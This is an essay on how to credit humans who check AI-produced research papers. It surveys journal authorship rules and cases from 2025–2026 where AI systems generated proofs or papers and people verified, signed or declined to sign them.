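# Author or verifier: crediting the human who checks an AI-produced research paper

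## Authors, contributors and reviewers: the conventions before AI

A research paper's byline, the list of names under its title, credits the people who produced the work. Journals, universities and learned societies have detailed rules about authorship, most of them written when only people could do research. AI systems now find proofs, run experiments and draft whole papers, and the person who sends such a paper to a journal may have only set the task, checked the output or rewritten it. That person might be an author in the ordinary sense, a verifier who checked a machine's result and vouches for it without having produced it, or merely someone to thank at the end. Which of these they are depends a good deal on what a byline is for.

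Many journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* begins by stating that authorship brings recognition, with academic, social and financial consequences, and accountability for what the journal prints. Together these give authors a reason to check a paper, since they stand to gain if it is correct and lose if it is wrong.

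Researchers have reason to fight over credit because their careers depend on it. Partin and Hosseini (2025), in *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool*, explain that universities decide tenure and promotion largely on metrics that count citations to peer-reviewed papers, and that the same papers feed university rankings. They cite a Wellcome Trust survey of 4,267 researchers in which 40% had experienced others taking credit for their work. The in-house research programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) handles about a dozen new authorship disputes a year. Its rulings are binding, and if a researcher ignores one, NIH may ask the journal to withdraw or retract the paper. Career pressure to publish is also old. Thompson (1983), in *Author vs. Referee*, admitted that when his university reviewed his salary, he wrote a dozen papers from the unpublished results that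 were easiest to write up.

### What ICMJE asks of an author

The revision that ICMJE (2026) announced in January added a section on AI and left the committee's four criteria for authorship as they were. An author must meet all of them:

1. Contribution: "substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work", or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Drafting or review: writing the paper, or "reviewing it critically for important intellectual content".
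3. Approval: agreeing to the final version before publication.
4. Accountability: agreeing to answer for every aspect of the work, so that someone investigates and settles any question about its accuracy or integrity.

People who meet only some of these belong in the acknowledgements.

Suppose a mathematician spends three weeks on a ten-page proof that an AI system wrote. She reads every line, finds a gap in one lemma and refuses to pass the paper until the system closes it. That is critical review for intellectual content by any fair reading. She can approve the final version, and she can agree to answer for it, probably better than anyone else could, since nobody else knows the proof as well. Any careful checker can meet the criteria on review, approval and accountability. (Agreeing to answer for a paper is easier than being able to. *greCAPTCHA* (2026), on how journals might test authors'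 understanding, points out that a signed authorship declaration records that someone accepted responsibility and is no evidence that they understand the work well enough to bear it.)

The dispute over verifiers depends on the remaining criterion, substantial contribution. Under the ICMJE rules, anyone who has made a substantial contribution must get the chance to review, draft and approve the paper, so a group cannot exclude a colleague by never showing them the draft. No matching rule counts reviewing and approving a paper as a substantial contribution. The rules also do not define "substantial". A statistician who reanalyses a trial's data can point to the word "analysis" in the criterion, but a proof has no data, and someone or something else had already conceived it before the mathematician opened the file.

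Other bodies apply similar tests in different words. NIH, as Partin and Hosseini quote it, accepts "carefully reading and confirming" a manuscript in place of drafting it, which describes a verifier's work almost exactly, but it also requires a significant contribution to the conceptualization, design, execution or interpretation of the research. The American Mathematical Society (2005) asks for a significant contribution to a paper's content and adds that everyone who has made one must be offered authorship. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society in computing, requires an identifiable human being who has made "substantial and demonstrable intellectual contributions" and takes full responsibility for all the content; the mathematician Michael Harris reproduces the rule in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. A checker might argue that verification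 counts as "execution" under the NIH rule. Under the other two, the checker's eligibility depends on how broadly one reads "significant" or "intellectual".

### Contributor roles, acknowledgements, gifts and ghosts

A list of authors' names doesn't show who did what. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), released in 2014, provides standard terms for describing each person's contribution. NISO, the US body for information standards, publishes the official list, *CRediT role descriptors*, which has 14 roles: conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing (original draft), and writing (review and editing). One person can hold several roles, and a paper need not use them all. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*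 (2026) cites a count by Allen and colleagues, who found that about 850,000 papers, or 22.5% of the 2024 publications with full text in one large database, used CRediT roles.

Validation is the role closest to a verifier's work. NISO defines it as verifying, as part of the main activity or separately, that results and other outputs can be reproduced. NISO does not say whether validation merits authorship, since CRediT "is not designed to determine authorship", but Maddi and Teixeira da Silva (2024) used it for that purpose in *Beyond Authorship*. Under their test, validation alone is enough if the person also approves the final version and accepts accountability, while funding acquisition, project administration, resources and supervision are not enough. They found that 9.14% of 81,823 papers published in *PLOS ONE* from January 2018 to June 2023 had at least one author whose declared roles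 did not meet the test. They had to assume that everyone listed had met the approval and accountability conditions and declared their roles accurately, so the true share may be higher.

NIH's investigators weigh the roles differently from Maddi and Teixeira da Silva. When a dispute reaches them, they give each party a spreadsheet of the 14 roles to fill in. Partin and Hosseini report that the roles weighing most on authorship or its order are conceptualization, investigation, project administration, supervision and writing the original draft. That group omits validation and includes two of the roles that Maddi and Teixeira da Silva rule out. These disputes arose in biomedical laboratories, where most of the labour is producing data, so they are weak evidence about proofs. Still, two careful attempts to turn the same 14 roles into a test of authorship gave conflicting results. Journals have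 not settled on one test either. The PLOS journals followed ICMJE until May 2023, when they adopted a definition that McNutt and colleagues had proposed in 2018. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* likewise calls that definition more practical.

ICMJE says that people who only raised money, supervised in a general way, or helped with language and proofreading should be listed in the acknowledgements, with a description of what each person did. It also says editors should see written permission from everyone acknowledged, because readers may take an acknowledgement as an endorsement of the findings. ACM prefers that acknowledgements use CRediT roles, so a paper can credit someone with validation without making them an author.

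Gift authorship (also "honorary" or "guest" authorship) means naming someone who did too little to earn it, and ghost authorship means leaving out someone who did enough. ACM treats both as violations of its publication policy. Gift authorship is far more common. In *And the credit goes to …*, a survey of social scientists, about 43% of some 1,880 papers had at least one honorary author by ICMJE's criteria, against about 3% with a ghost author. Only 134 of those honorary authors had contributed nothing, so most had done something that the criteria do not count as enough. Medicine shows a similar gap between practice and the criteria. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pools surveys in which 18% of researchers, shown ICMJE's criteria, called a co-author honorary. When researchers instead listed what their co-authors had done and the surveyors applied the criteria,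 the figure was 51%. The surveys are of low quality by the meta-analysis's own account, but so wide a difference suggests that working scientists draw the line more generously than ICMJE does. Even so, in *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent*, 52% of health researchers thought the practice never or rarely justified, while 20% reported that their department put a senior member on every paper.

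A mathematician who spent three weeks checking an AI-produced proof has clearly done more than a department head who is listed as an author by default. This is an argument about fairness between two people, and an advocate of strict bylines can answer it by removing the department head instead of adding the mathematician.

### Why a referee is not an author

Journals already use referees, or peer reviewers, who are experts an editor asks to assess a submitted manuscript and who receive no authorship for it. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* describes their task as "unbiased, independent, critical assessment", which resembles the critical review that counts towards authorship. But referees only advise the editor, who is responsible for the decision to publish. They must declare interests that might bias them, keep the manuscript confidential and not appropriate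 its ideas, and in mathematics they normally stay anonymous. A referee who could become an author would have a stake in acceptance, and an anonymous one could hardly answer to readers after publication.

Referees also check less than outsiders often assume. Thompson, who edited a journal, thought an overworked referee could reasonably rely on an author's reputation for accuracy. That shortcut requires an author who has already checked the work and has a reputation to lose.

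Sometimes a referee contributes real mathematics. In *after submitting my paper to a journal* (2022), a question on the forum Academia Stack Exchange, a writer whose referee had found a much better proof of the main theorem asked what to do. The replies favoured printing the referee's proof with thanks to the anonymous referee, though one commenter had heard of referees who became co-authors in this way. Thompson once submitted a paper of conjectures in the hope that the referee would supply the missing idea, which he held to be permissible with an acknowledgement. (After 14 months the referee recommended acceptance, offered no idea, and the editor rejected the paper.)

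The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, discussed a harder case. A reviewer had given a paper a very good report, and after publication it emerged that he had designed its experiment. The authors wanted to add him to the byline. The editors refused and, after considering retraction, published a correction that put him in the acknowledgements. Design counts as a substantial contribution under ICMJE's wording, but he lost the credit because he had acted as an independent judge of his own work. Nobody held that checking a paper ruled out authorship in general, and an author can still be added late in the process. Under COPE's *Addition of extra author — before publication* (2021), major changes after review, such as new data, may justify it.

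The verifier of a machine's result has a different role. She works for the paper rather than the editor, signs her name, and may have no human author whose care she can rely on.

### What a place on the byline means in different fields

How much a verifier would gain from authorship depends on the field. In biomedical research, the first author did the most work and usually wrote the first draft, while the last is the senior scientist who led and supervised the project. Authors listed in between get less credit. For disputed papers, NIH has the parties go through each figure and mark who acquired, analysed or interpreted its data. According to Partin and Hosseini, someone who conceived a project and designed its experiments but left may well rank below those who stayed to collect the data and write.

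Mathematicians mostly don't rank authors this way. The American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015) explains that joint work in mathematics is a sharing of ideas, that asking who contributed which idea is often meaningless, and that authors therefore traditionally appear in alphabetical order, as they did on almost 60% of joint papers in 2009–2013. Elsewhere alphabetical order is rare and becoming rarer. Waltman's *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing* (2012) found that authors deliberately chose it for fewer than 4% of publications across all fields in 2011, and that the practice was most common in mathematics, economics and high energy physics. An extra name in the middle of a biology paper's author list takes little credit from the first author. On a two-person mathematics paper, the verifier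 would appear as an equal of whoever had the idea, and readers could not tell which was which.

Particle physics extended authorship furthest. In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Harris draws on the historian Peter Galison to recount that a Stanford detector collaboration ruled in 1988 that all its physicists were authors of every physics paper, and that its engineers were also authors of the first. In 1994 a Fermilab collaboration asked its authors to spend twelve hours a week on a mixed list of duties. Harris concludes that authorship is a social convention, which communities settle by political means. These cases support his view that the rules can change, but they don't show that every rule works equally well for readers who need to know whom to credit and whom to ask when something is wrong.

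### The steps of a paper

CRediT was created when it was safe to assume that a person filled every role. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), a study of *PLOS ONE* papers, groups the roles into broader domains such as ideation, data and coding, execution, and writing. It puts both formal analysis and validation under execution. For a machine-generated result, meaning one whose main ideas came from an AI system, execution has to be split, because the machine may do the analysis and a human the validation. A division into six steps suits such results better.

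| Step | What happens | Nearest CRediT role |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Someone picks a question and decides what would count as an answer | Conceptualization |
| Prompting | Someone sets the AI system its task, perhaps with hints or a method | Methodology, if the prompt supplies one |
| Generating | A person or a system finds the main ideas, or runs the experiment | Formal analysis, investigation, software |
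| Checking | Someone reads the argument line by line, reruns the code or repeats the experiment | Validation |
| Repairing | Someone fills a gap or replaces a faulty step | Formal analysis, methodology |
| Writing up | Someone turns the result into a paper and cites earlier work | The two writing roles |

The steps repeat and overlap. A checker who supplies a missing lemma has begun to repair the proof, and if the lemma was the hard part, she has also done some of the generating. Prompting ranges from pasting in a famous open problem to weeks of steering. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes that humans may delegate execution so long as they define the problem, the assumptions and the criteria for verification, and keep a practical ability to correct or reject the results. A researcher who does all that also has a good claim to authorship under the older conventions. A prompter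 who copied the problem from a list and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one meets very few of these conditions.

Help with wording raises none of these difficulties. ICMJE already holds that language editing does not make a human an author, so a researcher who has a chatbot smooth the English of her own theorem is still its author and need only disclose the tool. If the system found the proof, her own contribution is the question and perhaps a list of corrections. The system cannot be named as the author instead, because both ICMJE and ACM keep AI off the byline, ICMJE because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the work. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) reports an editors' panel at which an audience member asked who should get the credit when a powerful system produces correct and creative research but cannot be a co-author. The panel left the question open.

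These conventions are hard to apply to a paper that a machine generated and a human checked, whether or not the human also did some of the other steps. If checking is not a substantial contribution, naming that person as an author is gift authorship, but without a human author no one is accountable for the paper.

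## How papers produced by AI have been signed

Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have signed papers produced by AI with the name of a company, a model or an invented scholar, or with their own names. Most of these papers were preprints or files on a company's website when people began to argue about them, and no editor had ruled on the bylines. The names therefore reflect what the people involved thought was right or useful.

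### OpenAI and the unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitably scaled square grid give a number that grows only slightly faster than n, and for decades most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI disproved this by finding, for some fixed ε greater than zero, arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. OpenAI reported that a group of outside mathematicians had checked the proof. The byline of the technical paper named only "OpenAI".

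The computer scientist Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity (2026), told readers that the paper had no human co-authors, but that Lijie Chen had used the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had verified the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, objected, telling the blog that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should single out the "people at the end of the funnel".

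Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow took up the objection in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) and agreed with Bubeck about this paper. The closest precedent he found was the paper in which CERN physicists confirmed the Higgs boson. Its author line reads "ATLAS Collaboration", after the group that runs one of the laboratory's detectors, and nearly three thousand authors are named at the end. Fortnow thought that if OpenAI sent its paper to a journal, it should likewise list everyone who had worked on the model and appoint a corresponding author to handle legal matters.

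The comparison supports a collective byline, but not the one OpenAI used. "ATLAS Collaboration" stands for a public list of names, so a physicist can show that she is on it and a reader with a question can find someone to ask. OpenAI's paper had no such list, and readers could not tell from the byline that Chen, Sellke and Sawhney were involved. ATLAS physicists also built their detector to do the physics in their papers, whereas most of the people who trained OpenAI's model were not working on discrete geometry. Bubeck's reasoning would make them authors of every theorem the model proves.

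Fortnow dealt with that problem by treating models differently before and after release. While a model is internal, its makers are authors of what it finds. Once the public can use it, it becomes a tool, and an outsider who solves an open problem with it, even with a single prompt, need only disclose its role. The rule is easy to apply, but it makes authorship depend on a product launch. If the same model produced the same proof from the same prompt the day before release and the day after, OpenAI would be an author of only the earlier one. Fortnow also ruled out authorship for mathematicians whose papers were in the training data, since researchers cite the work they rely on without making its writers co-authors.

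Commenters under his post disagreed with him and with each other. One attributed the missing names, without evidence, to marketing before a stock-market listing. Another thought the person who gave the prompt was the author, just as someone who publishes the results of a computer simulation is. A third replied that, according to the paper, an AI system had also generated the prompt.

OpenAI's theorem gave no figure for ε. Within days the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin supplied one in a paper he signed alone, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin 2026). He kept the basic strategy of the model's proof, made every step explicit and sharpened it. His ε is within a factor of 24 of the largest value that the known upper bound allows. In the introduction he attributed the disproof to "a team at OpenAI", in which Chen used an internal model and Sellke and Sawhney did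 the verifying. Sawin thus credited three people whom the original byline had left out, and he counted the two verifiers as part of the team.

When one paper quickly improves on another, mathematicians often merge the two. Fortnow did not expect a merger here, and said he would have no idea how to sign a combined paper beyond listing Sawin and OpenAI.

Sawin was also one of nine outside mathematicians who wrote a companion paper about the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) state that the theorem "is due to an internal model at OpenAI". They describe their version of the proof as "human-digested", somewhat simplified and somewhat generalized. Each of the nine also contributes a section of remarks under their own name. They had checked, rewritten and improved the argument, and they signed the rewritten version without claiming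 the discovery. They could do this because a separate paper, under another name, already covered the discovery.

### Claude, and an older machine author

A commenter on Fortnow's post reported that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had announced its own disproof of the same conjecture, weaker than Sawin's, with its AI model Claude as an author.

Anthropic did this again with a more famous problem, the invariant subspace problem. It concerns operators, which are rules that move every point of a space in a linear way. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, ordinary geometry with infinitely many directions) must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, into itself. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. It also released a version of the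 proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), an internal research model gets the credit for both, while Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

Go Check Yourself, a website that audits such releases, then rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran it through three independent checking programs. It also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces rather than the wider class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. So at least two groups of people vouched for the result, one inside the company and one outside it, and neither is on the byline. The outside group published its check as a separate document.

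Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as a co-author since the late 1980s under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, which is Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1 he then used. Ekhad is the sole author of some papers, including a very short proof, published in 1990, of an identity called Dixon's theorem. But Ekhad ran programs that Zeilberger had written or commissioned, on problems he had chosen, and a reader who found a mistake knew to write to him. The byline may have been a joke, and it took credit from nobody. Claude's paper carries the name of a product, and no human had a role like Zeilberger's. The people closest to the paper did what a careful co-author does in the last weeks before submission.

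Even observers who are well disposed to everyone involved have not settled on a way to describe such cases. On November 20, 2026, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had got the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers, with a proof that came with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Four days later, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson called the same result Anthropic's proof, in a sentence that did not mention Alpöge.

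### The three people who checked a spanning-tree algorithm

The closest case to a verifier on the byline comes from the same week and concerns the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. Computer scientists have studied how to find one since the 1920s, and for decades they wanted a deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a randomized method of that speed in 1995, and Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without randomness in 2000.

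On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) on the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a preprint server for theoretical computer science. All three signed the paper. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they state that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They say that they carefully verified the argument and then worked "to simplify and clarify the treatment".

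Few authors have said so openly that they contributed so little to the ideas. Of a paper's six steps, the machine did the generating, and the three authors did the checking and the writing up. They also set the machine its task, though by their own description the prompting took little thought. Choosing the problem can't have taken much either, since everybody in the field knew it. Aaronson mentions that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

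Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the invariant subspace paper and improved its presentation, but did not put their names on the byline. Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified the AI's work on their paper, and theirs are the only names on its byline. Going by these descriptions, the human work was nearly the same, though neither includes the hours spent or the difficulty of the reading. The two cases differed in who else could sign. Anthropic owned its model and wanted to publicize what it could do. Khanna, Putterman and Song were using a released product whose maker had no part in their project, so if they had left their names off, the paper would have had no names on it.

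Other researchers started building on the algorithm within a week. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, proved that any method needs more than 1.641 comparisons per link in the worst case, and gave one that needs fewer than 5.824. An earlier follow-up, dated November 27, had given an upper bound of 944. In his introduction, Zadeh writes that Khanna, Putterman and Song "proved" the linear bound. His table of the problem's history gives them a row in the same form as the rows for Karger, Klein and Tarjan and for Chazelle, and does not mention 6.2 Astra.

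Zadeh followed the usual practice in mathematics of citing a paper by the names on it. Sawin had to look beyond a company's name to say who had done what, so he mentioned both the model and the verifiers. Zadeh had no such need, because the byline listed people. This is only one citation, but the mechanism is general. The authors' explanation stays in their own paper, while their names are repeated wherever the theorem is cited. A reader who meets the algorithm in a textbook in ten years will probably think Khanna, Putterman and Song invented it, although they took care to deny it.

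### Other papers under human names

In several other cases researchers have credited the machine with the ideas and signed the paper themselves. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), on a question in discrete geometry related to unit distances, has a single human author. The machine's part was narrower than in the spanning-tree paper. The paper describes a known kind of construction, carried over to number fields, and credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro with the one step that improved the exponent from 4/5 to 2/3, the best possible. The author calls this step a "decisive new idea" that is "entirely due to GPT-5.6 Pro", and in the acknowledgements also thanks the model for helping to develop the proof and prepare the manuscript.

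If a colleague had supplied that idea, the paper would have had two authors. Fortnow imagined a similar case, in which he and a student wrote a paper by email, each putting in equal effort, and he then discovered that the student had mostly been pasting Fortnow's messages into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. He would take the student off the byline, but he would feel strange signing the paper alone.

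An AI model that anyone can pay to use may also give several people ideas for the same problem at once. Scientific American reports that a researcher named Ragavan e-mailed a colleague, Lin, about a new proof. Lin was in a meeting with his adviser, Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he heard about a different proof of the same result. That day Ragavan submitted one preprint, and Ananth submitted another with Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles. Both papers credited the same new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, with the core ideas. Part of the explanation is that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the open question at the same institute earlier that month.

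Two independent discoverers ordinarily share the credit because each had the idea. Here neither paper's authors had the idea; they had mainly recognised a good question and put it to the right system. If that earns a place on the byline, whoever posed the question at the institute has a claim too.

Liam Price prompted an AI system for a solution to Erdős problem 1196, but he could not vouch for the proof himself, and experts verified it. A rule that rewards prompting would therefore pick a different author from a rule that rewards checking. The spanning-tree paper avoids this choice because the same three people did both the prompting and the checking.

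A paper from Google calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Google's researchers refer to it as "Feng26", using the surname and year of a standard mathematical citation. But according to The Daily Star's *When AI writes a maths paper, who is the mathematician?*, the company's Gemini Deep Think system produced the paper without human involvement in the reasoning. Researchers reviewed the findings and communicated them.

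Finally, Zadeh signed alone and thanked ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for help in "developing the arguments", preparing the arithmetic checks and drafting the text. This could mean that he tried out his own ideas on a chatbot or that it gave him most of the proof. Khanna, Putterman and Song made the AI's role in their paper clear.

### Machine-learning papers and blind review

Two machine-learning companies ran tests of AI-produced papers in 2025, partly for publicity. One of them, Sakana AI in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist-v2, a system that proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code for an experiment, plots the results and drafts the paper. Sakana's researchers gave it the broad theme of a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and chose three of the papers it produced to submit. The workshop's organisers had agreed to take part, and the reviewers knew that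 some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which. One of the three papers received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance.

Sakana then withdrew the paper, as agreed with the organisers beforehand, because the field had not yet decided whether to publish AI-generated papers. The reviewing was double-blind, so the reviewers saw no names, and because the paper was withdrawn, nobody had to decide whose names to put on it. Sakana's researchers also reviewed the three papers themselves, found mistakes in the citations, and judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

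The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the start-up Intology, for its 2025 main conference, which is much harder to get into than a workshop. The paper described a way to coax language models into breaking their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Intology reported that Zochi had carried out the research and that the company's staff had only made figures, formatted citations and made minor fixes, but the paper appeared under the names of people at Intology.

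By Intology's description, its staff did less work on the content of their paper than Khanna, Putterman and Song did on theirs, yet both groups appear in the byline. Intology and Sakana each had a system to promote, so their accounts may understate how much the humans did. An academic who signs a machine's theorem is tempted to overstate the human contribution.

### An invented scholar

Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025), in *Project Rachel*, instead gave the machine a human-sounding name, Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar". They created Rachel So in March 2025 to see how academic institutions would treat an AI author. They report "10+" papers published under the name by October, but the text later gives 13 and the list of publications has 16 titles. The papers were about AI in academic life, authorship and publishing ethics (one is on ghost authorship). The researchers chose these subjects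 because errors there would do less harm than in medicine or the natural sciences.

At first a Python script sent a topic to ScholarQA, a tool that summarises the scholarly literature, and turned the answer into a formatted manuscript. Later an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 looked up references in a database of papers and wrote the text. Both versions guaranteed that every cited work existed, which is a much weaker check than reading the paper to see whether its sources support its claims.

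Since journals and preprint servers do not accept AI authors, Monperrus and colleagues put the papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar found and indexed them. Every paper stated that Rachel So "is an AI scientist", but her Google Scholar profile did not. On August 16, 2025, the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited her to review a manuscript, apparently without knowing that she was an AI, and the researchers declined. Ten days later, a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden became the first work to cite her. Monperrus and colleagues think the student probably did not know either. They had considered naming her "Rachel AI-Generated" but decided against it because prejudice against AI would have distorted the experiment.

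The project shows that a disclosure inside a paper can fail to reach the people who use the paper, as happened with the spanning-tree algorithm. It ran for only a few months, with one invented author and a handful of citations, so it cannot show how often this would happen. Monperrus and colleagues signed their report with their own names, each with a footnote that begins "Human".

### The offer over the Navier–Stokes proof

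In September 2026 the dispute reached a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and an internal OpenAI system proved that they can break down. Under a smooth force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, describes what the company's staff did. After hearing rumours on September 1 that others had solved two of the prize problems, they set their new model to work on all the open ones. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can use tools and exchange messages. When some agents solved a related question about the simpler Euler equations, the staff moved others over to Navier–Stokes.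 They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced a proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and steered the search, and a computer checked the proof.

The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI contacted them. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result, in which he would acknowledge that the company's model had solved it. He also alleges that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI says it offered a concurrent release and a joint announcement that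 would recognise the pair's priority, and that it offered to show them its prompts and later the proof. The two accounts could both be true, but OpenAI's does not cover who would write or sign a paper. OpenAI released the proof itself.

If Buckmaster's account is right, he was offered authorship although he had not set the problem, prompted the model, found the proof or checked it. That is gift authorship in the ordinary sense, even with an honest acknowledgement, and the giver would have gained a respected mathematician's name on its theorem. A mathematics commentator on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), called the arrangement "laundering the proof", or else a way to leave Buckmaster with the work of digesting it. The commentator added that turning more than a hundred pages of machine output into a proper article would be "a monumental and thankless effort", and that OpenAI's own employees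 should do it.

These two complaints support different conclusions. Merely lending a name to a paper earns no credit, but someone who spends months making a machine's proof readable has done at least as much as Khanna, Putterman and Song. If they belong on their byline, he might belong on the byline of the paper he worked on. Buckmaster would have had the byline before doing any of that work.

### Cases and bylines

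| Case | What the machine did | What people did | Byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by Shalosh B. Ekhad (from the late 1980s) | Ran programs that proved identities | Zeilberger chose the problems and directed the programs | Ekhad, alone or with Zeilberger |
| Rachel So's papers (2025) | Wrote whole papers | Monperrus and colleagues chose the topics and built the system | Rachel So |
| The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper (2025) | Hypothesis, experiments, text | Sakana's staff gave the theme, selected the paper and reviewed it | None; Sakana withdrew it |
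| Zochi's conference paper (2025) | The research, by Intology's account | Intology's staff made figures and minor fixes | People at Intology |
| Google's "Feng26" paper | All the reasoning | Researchers reviewed and communicated it | Cited under a human surname |
| Unit distance disproof (May 2026) | Found the proof | Chen used the model; Sellke and Sawhney verified | OpenAI |
| Companion to that proof (2026) | Supplied the original proof | Nine outside mathematicians digested and generalized it | The nine mathematicians |
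| Explicit unit distance bound (May 2026) | Supplied the proof that Sawin improved | Sawin sharpened every step | Sawin |
| Minimal distance exponent (July 2026) | Supplied the decisive idea | One mathematician wrote the paper around it | That mathematician |
| Two preprints on one result (2026) | Supplied the core ideas of both | Ragavan; Ananth and Sahai | Ragavan on one, Ananth and Sahai on the other |
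| Minimum spanning tree (November 2026) | Generated the main ideas | Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
| Invariant subspace problem (December 2026) | Found the counterexample and proved it in Lean | Anthropic's researchers read, confirmed and improved the presentation | Claude |

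## Contribution: does checking a machine's result earn authorship?

Khanna, Putterman and Song put their names to a theorem whose main ideas, by their own account, came from a machine. The case against doing so fits into a short argument:

1. An author must have made a substantial intellectual contribution to the paper.
2. Giving an AI system its task is not a substantial intellectual contribution, and neither is checking its answer.
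3. So a person who only prompted and checked is not an author.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants checkers on the byline has to reject one of its premises. But most of the arguments against these bylines concern prompting, which is a different kind of work from checking. Few people would defend authorship for someone who pastes a famous conjecture into a model and posts the output, but it is much harder to dismiss the claim of someone who spent three weeks checking the proof before signing it.

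### Does an author have to contribute ideas?

In computing, ACM explicitly asks for "intellectual contributions". ICMJE's wording is broader and includes acquiring data as a substantial contribution, even when the work is mostly labour. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination with over 15,000 co-authors, thousands of whom had helped to collect and interpret data.

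The data from patients' forms are part of what a medical paper reports, and without them it has no finding. A checker could argue that reading a hard proof for three weeks takes more thought than filling in those forms, but the proof is complete before she opens it. She adds a reason to believe it, which matters a great deal if machine proofs are often wrong but less if a computer has already verified this one.

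Some mathematicians think credit should follow the ideas, even if that means crediting a machine. Tim Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medallist, has not signed the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI with more than 3,000 signatories. One of his doubts concerns its recommendation that credit should continue to belong to humans. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post from July 2026, he writes that nobody has credited the unit distance disproof itself to a human, and that nobody should. Harris reports on Silicon Reckoner that Tom Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, objects to the same passage. Harris himself wants only human authors, on the grounds that a machine has no intention of being an author. He does not argue that the person who checks its work has earned authorship.

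### "AI generated, human verified"

In *Where I Stand on AI* (2026), Vladimir Lazić, a mathematician at Saarland University, attacks papers labeled "AI generated, human verified", which he says began to appear in large numbers in mid-May 2026. In his account, someone prompts one or more AI agents to settle a conjecture, often using several companies' systems to improve the odds of a correct proof. The agents produce a draft many hours later. The person often isn't an expert in the draft's methods, so another agent translates it into the language of a proof assistant, sometimes as thousands of lines that no human could check quickly. Yet another agent writes the paper, and the person polishes it, adds references and posts it with a note about human verification.

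If that is what happened, the label is false, because a program did the verifying. Lazić names no papers and gives no count, so it is hard to tell how many fit the description. The complaint also doesn't apply to a person who really did check the result.

Lazić imagines a professor who gives a problem to a PhD student. The student struggles with it for months and comes back with a written solution. The professor thanks the student, makes cosmetic changes and posts the paper as sole author, with a note that the work is "student generated, professor verified". Lazić asks how this differs from what the signers of AI papers do.

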